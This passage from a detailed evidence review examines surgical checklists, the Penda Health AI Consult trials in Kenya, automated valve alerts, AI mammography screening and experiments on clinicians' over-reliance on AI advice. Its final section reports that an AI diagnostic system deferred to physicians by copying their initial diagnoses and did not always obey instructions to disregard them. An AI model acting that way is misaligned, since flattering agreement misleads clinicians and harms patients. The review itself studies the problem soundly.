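Neither change in Ontario's overall rates was statistically significant. The province's overall death rate before the checklist was already below the rate that the eight cities reached with it, but three fifths of Ontario's operations were day cases, and a fifth were on the eye. Its inpatients had about as much room to improve as the patients in the eight cities, because they died about as often before the checklist. Their death rate fell by only 8%, a change that could also be due to chance.

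#### Poor use or poor evidence

Supporters of the checklist blame the way hospitals used it. Ontario didn't require formal team training. Hospitals self-reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted those figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a critique published by Longwoods, writers including people who led checklist work in Toronto object to the study's method and warn that publishing the study could do patients a disservice.

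Evidence from the Netherlands seems to support them, but it probably overstates the checklist's effect. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death were 77% lower than before in those operations, and no lower in the rest. A checklist is unlikely to prevent three deaths in four. More likely, teams skip it in emergencies, when the patient is already close to death, so a completed form partly indicates a patient who was going to survive anyway. Poor training doesn't fully explain the Ontario results either, since 97 of the 101 hospitals had used an educational programme or special intervention to introduce the checklist.

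The other explanation is that the early studies overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, so any other improvement in those hospitals that year would have counted in the checklist's favour. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. And hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more, so the checklist would have looked like a success if only the six had published.

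Urbach and colleagues' own study was also an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison. The usual bias would have favored the checklist, because surgical results tend to improve over time, but they still found no clear benefit. Their complication records came from administrative data, which can miss many complications but are much less likely to miss deaths. They later returned to the dispute in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?*

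Later reviews haven't settled whether the WHO surgical checklist reduces complications and deaths. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses of the checklist. All three found fewer complications and about a quarter fewer deaths, but they relied mostly on observational studies, and he rated confidence in their results as critically low. Hospitals that use checklists carefully may also be better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

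Randomised evidence is limited but more favourable to checklists than the evidence from Ontario. Together, three trials of safety checklists with 6,060 patients found 41% fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 15% to 58%). One trial included 5,295 of those patients, and staff in all three knew when they were using the checklist.

These results conflict less than the headlines about them do. Ontario's confidence interval runs from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, which rules out a halving of deaths but is consistent with a useful reduction. A fall of 15% to 20% would fit both Ontario and the randomised trials. My guess is that the true effect is no larger than that in a reasonably well-run hospital, and larger where teams had been skipping basic steps.

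To learn more, researchers would have to watch how teams use the checklist. Without a description of this, they can't distinguish a team that stopped to confirm which kidney to remove from one that ticked the box after the operation had begun. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, a review of 300 studies, found that only 38% described how staff completed the checklist. In those studies, the benefits were clearer for staff than for patients.

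## Field trials of AI that checks clinicians as they work

AI Consult is a tool that comments on clinicians' notes at Penda Health in Kenya. Because software can log every warning and whatever the clinician changed afterwards, researchers can study its daily use as a real-time check more closely than that of a surgical checklist, which leaves little record of how the team used it. Researchers have studied AI Consult twice on real patients, first during a rollout to half of Penda's clinicians in early 2025 and then in a randomised trial that began four days after the rollout ended. In both studies, outside doctors gave better ratings to the records of clinicians who had the software, but neither study showed that more patients recovered.

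### From a button to a background check

Penda's first decision support used no AI. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its record system to remind clinicians of the national guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to those guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The reminders did not help the many patients whose problems the trees didn't cover.

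In February 2024 Penda added a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can comment on almost any case. A clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked a button, chose which part of the visit to ask about and read the reply. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the replies 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none that were unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. OpenAI attributes the limited uptake to clinicians having to ask for help, which interrupted their time with the patient.

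Sixty per cent is high compared with the average of 34% that Kouri and colleagues found for optional tools. A bigger problem with a button may be that clinicians press it when they have doubts, so those who are wrong but confident have no reason to use it.

The version in both studies, which Penda introduced in January 2025, needs no request. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines) and moves on, the record system sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. The prompt includes a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of how serious different problems are. The result appears as one of three colours:

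- **Green** is a tick, and means that the model found nothing to worry about.
- **Yellow** is a ringing bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** is a pop-up for a serious concern, a soft stop that she only has to acknowledge.

Even a yellow alert can lead to a serious diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. (Clinical officers train for three years and then treat patients on their own.) The AI tool showed her a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

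Much of Penda's design work went into deciding when to interrupt. Early testers saw nothing when all was well, so they waited in case a warning was coming, and Penda added the green tick to show that they could move on. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history appeared so often that Penda relaxed the standard, but it kept red alerts for missing vital signs. For a while, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next section, which produced another alert because it was unfinished. Replies also slowed as more clinicians used the tool at once, until engineers got the average below three seconds.

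Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the AI's comments arrived when the decision had already taken effect. This turned the real-time check into a later review, and Penda had to coach these clinicians to type during the visit.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits. A panel of 108 doctors who knew nothing about the software read the records of 5,666 visits and judged whether each contained a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors, with 95% confidence intervals.

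| Type of error | February: training only | March and April: with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These relative reductions imply that in March and April the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. The gains of about 6 and 7 percentage points are close to the average of 5.8 points for older decision support. AI Consult achieved them across all of primary care, which no set of hand-written rules could cover, but the panel still found errors in nearly half the treatment plans.

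#### Coaching as a form of later review

The rollout was a quality-improvement project and lacked some features of a trial. Penda kept changing the software during February. The analysis excluded clinicians who left before the start, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it.

Clinicians with the tool also received feedback on how they used it, which matters more for the question of timing. The software ran silently for the other group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first weeks, showing the alerts made almost no difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved.

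Penda then began tracking how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved. It sent clinicians their own rate and their rank among colleagues, and had respected peers coach them every week. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

This is audit and feedback, and it included peer comparison and respected local colleagues, both of which were associated with larger effects in the Cochrane review. The 13% fall in treatment errors should therefore be credited to a real-time check combined with later review of how clinicians responded to it. In February, the software alone may have reduced errors by a third as much, or not at all. We can't tell exactly how much the coaching added, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap and the engineers were also fixing the slow replies.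 But a clinic that buys the software and skips the coaching shouldn't count on the March results.

The median visit also took more of the clinician's time with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

#### OpenAI's part, and how far to trust the ratings

OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development and selected the panel of doctors. Its staff also helped to analyse the data and write the paper. The panel didn't know who had the software, which limits bias, though analysts' choices could still introduce some.

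When two of the doctors read the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only a little better than chance, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a difference between groups, so it's unlikely to have produced the result. But it means that an "error" here is often one doctor's opinion.

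Two OpenAI models also rated the records, and their ratings showed a larger benefit, with 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. I'd give that little weight because clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, and another may apply similar criteria. Korom and colleagues also raise this possibility.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% didn't answer. Among those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patient satisfaction is also a poor measure of prescribing quality. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they left with the drug they had come for.

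Staff filed twelve safety reports during the rollout, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician couldn't see the red alerts that the software was generating in shadow mode. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The infant's clinician had the tool, which recommended oxygen, but red alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage and nobody knows whether she saw them. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. They knew how the cases had ended, so outcome bias may have made the alerts look more decisive than they would have seemed at the time.

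### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a more rigorous test immediately afterwards, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or the analysis.

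The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the software decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes no effect and a slight harm.

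#### Why the two figures point in opposite directions

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their table of patients suggests a possible cause. They randomised clinicians, and the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or return more readily, the group with more patients there will look worse regardless of the software's effect.

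An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

Failure is a fifth less common with AI in each clinic. But it is more common with AI overall, because most of the AI patients went to the clinic where failure is frequent. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. Adjusting for the clinician also matters, because one clinician with unusually many failures can noticeably change a total of about 100 failures.

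The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it comes from a statistical model applied to 196 failures, or about two per clinician. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but they were bound to look alike because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

#### How large a trial would need to be

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious for a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%, because many errors do no harm within two weeks and many patients with colds recover regardless of treatment.

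Under the trial's planning assumptions, a study would need roughly 45,000 patients to have a good chance of confirming a 23% fall from a rate of 2%, and roughly 140,000 to confirm a 13% fall. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, gave Michigan Public a figure close to the second, saying that 139,000 patients would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The paper mentions more than 100,000 patients for rarer events such as hospital admission and death. Mateen calls the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

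The confidence interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so AI Consult is unlikely to have done much harm of this kind, and it can't have transformed the clinics' results within 14 days. The trial provides less evidence about slower benefits. For example, if Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might well have got over his fever within 14 days and counted as a success.

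#### What the control group already had

At Penda, even clinicians without the tool had their work audited regularly, took part in peer reviews and received performance feedback through the record system. The trial therefore measured what a real-time check adds to later review. Under the simple model, a clinic with no audits might gain more from the software than Penda did.

The timing of the trial may have narrowed the gap further. It began at the same clinics just after the rollout, so unless the researchers kept everyone in the same group as during the rollout, some of the control clinicians had recently used AI Consult for eleven weeks. They may still have been applying what they learned from it.

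### Better records or better care

Clinicians with the tool did better on the trial's secondary measures. The panel of Kenyan family doctors rated 2,000 visits from their records. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for the completeness of the notes. All three differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the panel judged each diagnosis and plan from what the clinician wrote, without seeing the patient, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. A clinician who examines a child's ears and doesn't mention it will get a worse rating than one who does the same and writes it down. In the 2025 rollout, notes by clinicians with the tool were typically about 600 characters long at the end, compared with 490 for their colleagues. The trial's version also let clinicians copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the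 record.

The rollout's results fit this worry. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where the rating depends most on what the notes contain, and the smallest improvements were in tests and treatment. Some treatment errors were also failures to record advice or a follow-up plan.

The trial offers a few ways to look past the notes, and they are mostly discouraging.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
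|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Antimalarials given after a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 | 7 of 29 |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Of those, started on treatment | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| Young children diagnosed with acute malnutrition | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the groups are very small. Still, if the software had greatly improved treatment, the improvement should have appeared in at least one of the common conditions.

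Lower spending on antibiotics is the best sign of a real change, because better wording alone could not have caused it. After adjustment, spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), a saving of nearly four times what the model cost to run. Clinicians gave antibiotics to feverish patients about as often with AI as without it, so they may have chosen cheaper drugs or prescribed fewer antibiotics to other patients. The researchers added the spending analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

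I think that AI Consult improved both records and care, and that the ratings overstate how much care improved. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by recording a sample of consultations, or by having trained actors present the same illness to clinicians with and without the tool.

The next clinician to see the patient relies on good records, and so does anyone who audits the visit later. But software that improves the notes also makes poor care harder for an auditor to detect from the file.

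### What clinicians did with a thousand serious alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% combined. It rated another 40 as neutral and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed the advice in full in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%).

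The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Clinicians dismissed only 232 of the serious alerts, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. The panel seems to have thought that most clinicians who followed part of a sound recommendation should have followed the rest.

The same doubt about records applies here. A clinician may have skipped a test because the patient couldn't pay for it, or because she had just examined him and knew it was unnecessary. If she didn't write that down, the panel couldn't have known. Nobody asked the panel to assess similar decisions by clinicians without the tool either, so the 72% can't show whether the software made responses better or worse.

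The 92% figure also needs care, because the panel judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, while the simple model depends on whether the flagged decision was wrong. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being needed. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong. If her experience is typical, a clinician who acts on only some of the advice may be filtering it sensibly.

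The rollout gives a more direct test of the colours. Its panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours were also related to errors in diagnosis, but not in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. The green results are more troubling, because the panel found errors in a third of treatment plans with a green tick, and a clinician who takes it as approval will miss them.

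With only 42 unsafe or inappropriate outputs, the trial can't say much about how readily clinicians accept bad advice, which laboratory experiments test directly.

GPT-4o was already an ageing model when the trial ran. OpenAI reports that scores on its own test of health questions doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. A newer model would probably miss fewer errors and raise fewer pointless concerns. But Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since advice is of little use once the clinician has moved on. Clinicians also fully followed only a fifth of the advice, although nearly all of it was sound, so better advice would remove only one of the obstacles.

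### Heart-valve alerts that arrive days later

Real-time advice doesn't have to arrive within seconds if the decision can wait. The ALERT trial tested messages about two heart valve faults: severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing that can kill within about two years once symptoms begin, and serious mitral regurgitation, a leak. Doctors often find these faults on a heart scan but don't refer the patient. *Electronic Alerts Improve Treatment Rates of Valvular Heart Disease* (Krigel, 2025) describes an earlier American study, which found that messages within a week of the scan led to more valve replacements.

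*A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications for the Identification and Treatment* (Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which software made by Tempus AI searched scan reports for measurements that met fixed criteria, such as a valve opening of no more than one square centimetre. The software then looked for patients with no specialist appointment or operation planned. After people had checked the ambiguous cases, it sent the doctor a summary and the guideline's recommendations, between one and five days after the scan or the patient's discharge. The alert came after the visit but before the decision it concerned, so it counts as a real-time check on an omission.

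*Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* (Batchelor, Lindman and Coylewright, 2026) reports results for 765 clinicians and 2,016 scans. Within 90 days, 13.4% of patients in the alert group had a valve procedure, compared with 9.6% in the control group, and 22.7% saw a specialist heart team, compared with 17.9%. The main analysis compared pairs of patients, one from each group. The patient who had a procedure sooner won, and if neither had one, the patient who saw the team sooner won. Patients in the alert group had 1.27 wins for every loss (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.54).

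These are again process measures, and more patients died in the alert group. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) reports 43 deaths in that group (3.8% of scans) and 18 in the comparison group (2.0%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40, though this calculation doesn't allow for patients of the same doctor tending to be alike.

The alerts are still an unlikely cause of the additional deaths. The alert group had about 20 more deaths than the control group's rate would predict, but the alerts led to only about 43 additional procedures, so nearly half of those procedures would have had to be fatal. The groups may also have differed from the start. The alert group had slightly fewer clinicians, yet they ordered 29% more scans than the control group's clinicians did, which suggests that their patients weren't quite the same. Even so, a hospital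 that wants to adopt the alerts should ask for a longer follow-up that counts deaths.

Tempus sponsored the trial, and Medtronic, which makes heart valves, funded it. The trial counted an additional valve procedure as a success.

### Intensive care and breast screening

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, also found that processes improved more often than outcomes, in ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Five of the trials tested AI, and the rest tested other decision support. Eight trials improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. Two trials reported fewer deaths, one using a sepsis prediction model and the other a machine-learning early-warning system.

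Those two may be real successes, since a few hours' notice can save a patient with sepsis, and deaths are common enough in intensive care for a trial to detect a change. But most of the ten trials showed no consistent benefit to patients, so the two good results could also be luck. Many of the trials didn't properly describe how staff and software worked together, so it is hard to know what a hospital would have to copy to get the same results.

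The most encouraging results come from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) examines interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a scan that found nothing. These cancers are a good test of screening because they are the ones radiologists missed or could not yet have seen. The trial included 105,915 women (epocrates, *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial*, 2026).

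| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The false-alarm rates come from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP). The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, but it did not establish whether AI-supported reading was better.

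The difference in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant. If the groups were of equal size, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Further screening rounds are needed to tell how many fall into each category.

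MASAI probably succeeded where many alerts disappoint because the radiologist was already looking for what the software marked, and didn't have to interrupt a conversation or reconsider a plan she had explained to a patient. The trial is also a good example of combining real-time checks with later ones, since only the later count of interval cancers could show that it was safe for one radiologist to read most of the low-risk scans.

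### Clinicians' own skill

Penda's rollout suggests that clinicians can learn from a real-time check. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the visit came back red fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. Among colleagues for whom the software ran in shadow mode, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Relaxed thresholds can't explain the difference, because the same thresholds applied to both groups.

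What the clinicians learned is less clear. Some told the researchers that the tool had sharpened their skills and made them think harder about unnecessary medicines. But clinicians can also avoid red alerts by learning what triggers them, and these clinicians knew that their managers were tracking their alerts. Entering the vital signs every time is good practice and removes one common cause of alerts, but it doesn't make a clinician better at diagnosis. First alerts about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is harder to achieve through tidier notes, although fuller notes can prevent some of those alerts too.

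Not all clinicians improved, and the 10% who most often left red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect they had stopped paying attention.

The main contrary evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the live video. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, citing *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) by Budzyń and colleagues. In that study, doctors working without AI detected less after their centres introduced it than before.

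The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. Doctors might have been busier in the later period, or the patients they examined without AI might have had fewer growths to find. But the study measured how well people perform when the software is off, which is the right thing to measure. Penda measured how clinicians performed before each alert, while they knew that an alert would come if they made a mistake.

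The two results could both be right, because clinicians use the tools differently. A clinician at Penda has to commit to a diagnosis before she gets the software's feedback, so she practises the whole task at every visit and then learns what she missed. A doctor watching a video with the growths already highlighted gets less practice at finding them. If this explanation is right, advice given after a provisional decision should preserve skill better than advice given during the work, but no trial has compared the two over months.

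Penda could cheaply test whether clinicians retain what they learn from the alerts. It could switch some experienced users to shadow mode for a few weeks, tell them about the change, and count the red alerts they would have received. If the rate stayed near 35%, the lessons had lasted. If it rose back towards 45%, the clinicians had been relying on the alerts, or on knowing that someone was counting them.

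## Experiments on over-reliance and how to reduce it

The Penda trial contained too little bad advice to show how readily clinicians accept it. Experimenters avoid this problem by mixing deliberately wrong advice with good advice and counting how often people follow each.

### What planted errors measure

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always correct.

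| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. But they still did better overall, because the aid was usually right. If they had behaved the same way at any error rate, the aid would have stopped helping once about a fifth of its prompts were faulty. (The true threshold is probably higher, because the scoring seems to have counted students without the aid as right on all six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction.)

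Most of the students obeyed the aid when it contradicted a gauge they knew to be accurate, even though they underestimated how reliable the aid was. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

How bad over-reliance looks depends on the comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

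Those gaps include both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice, and only a comparison with no advice can separate the two. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment included that comparison. Students missed harmful orders 70 percentage points more often with faulty software than with correct alerts. With no alerts, they missed them 41 points more often than with correct alerts, so 41 of the 70 points came from losing the software's help and the other 29 came from relying on it when it was wrong.

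*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The increase was presumably in the odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold.

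A remedy for over-reliance has to be tested on cases where the advice is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because people can resist bad advice by ignoring all advice. In the simple model, the remedy should lower b, the chance that someone heeds a false flag, without changing a, the chance that they heed a correct one.

### Doctors trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half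 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

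Only half the cases contained errors, so an average loss of 14 points implies a loss of about 28 points on each flawed case, if scores on the sound cases didn't change. Using AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case. Both estimates are rough, because a physician who caught one error may have stopped trusting the next recommendation, in which case some of the loss came from sound cases.

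No group worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice that the second group never got. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps them tell right advice from wrong. It does show that a good deal of over-reliance remains after 20 hours of training.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

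The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone's set contained three planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a red, yellow or green light for each case. Each rating was an average of the ratings given by three language models from different families.

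Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average combines sound and flawed cases, so several patterns could produce it. The signals might have raised scores by 15 points on the flawed cases and not changed them on the sound ones. Or they might have raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones, because a yellow light discouraged physicians from following good advice.

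In a clinic, advice is wrong much less than half the time. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 2.5.

Planted errors may also make the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. If ChatGPT's recommendation was sound before the researchers altered it, other good models would tend to disagree with the altered version. When a model makes an error on its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and the light would stay green. A physician who follows the light is also still relying on AI, with three more models involved.

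*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that showing people an AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The review of medical education adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A rating from other models might work better than confidence levels or explanations because it adds a second opinion.

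The lights probably make physicians less likely to accept a planted error, since the 7.6-point gain is hard to explain otherwise. It is still unclear whether they also discourage physicians from following good advice, and the answer should determine whether a hospital uses them.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer first, as Fogliato and colleagues did with veterinary radiologists.

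Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others. Participants suggested ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the three designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

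*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with doctors. It compared two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4 among 70 American physicians. Twenty-seven saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then kept or revised them. In both groups, the system could show the two opinions side by side, point out where they differed and criticise each diagnosis.

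| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before seeing the AI | not measured | 75% |
| Average final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The AI alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median). The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 in favour of the AI going first). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. For the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

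This is a weak reason to show the advice first, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and their AI outscored the unaided physicians by 12 points. When the AI is that much better, anything that moves people towards its answers raises their scores. The same influence would do harm on cases where the AI was wrong, but there were too few of those to affect the average much.

The group that answered first shows the effect that checking a provisional decision can have, because every case was scored before and after the check. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. The rises added up to 102 points and the falls to 13, so physicians gained about eight points for each one they lost. In the simple model, the check performed far above its break-even rate.

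Goh, Gallo and colleagues had earlier found no significant gain from ordinary GPT-4 with the same cases and scoring (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their system's design. Their physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

#### When the AI copies the doctor

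Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI can defer to the person, a problem that most work on over-reliance overlooks. In a random sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but 3% of the time when the AI did. Instructing the AI to disregard the physician's answer didn't always work.

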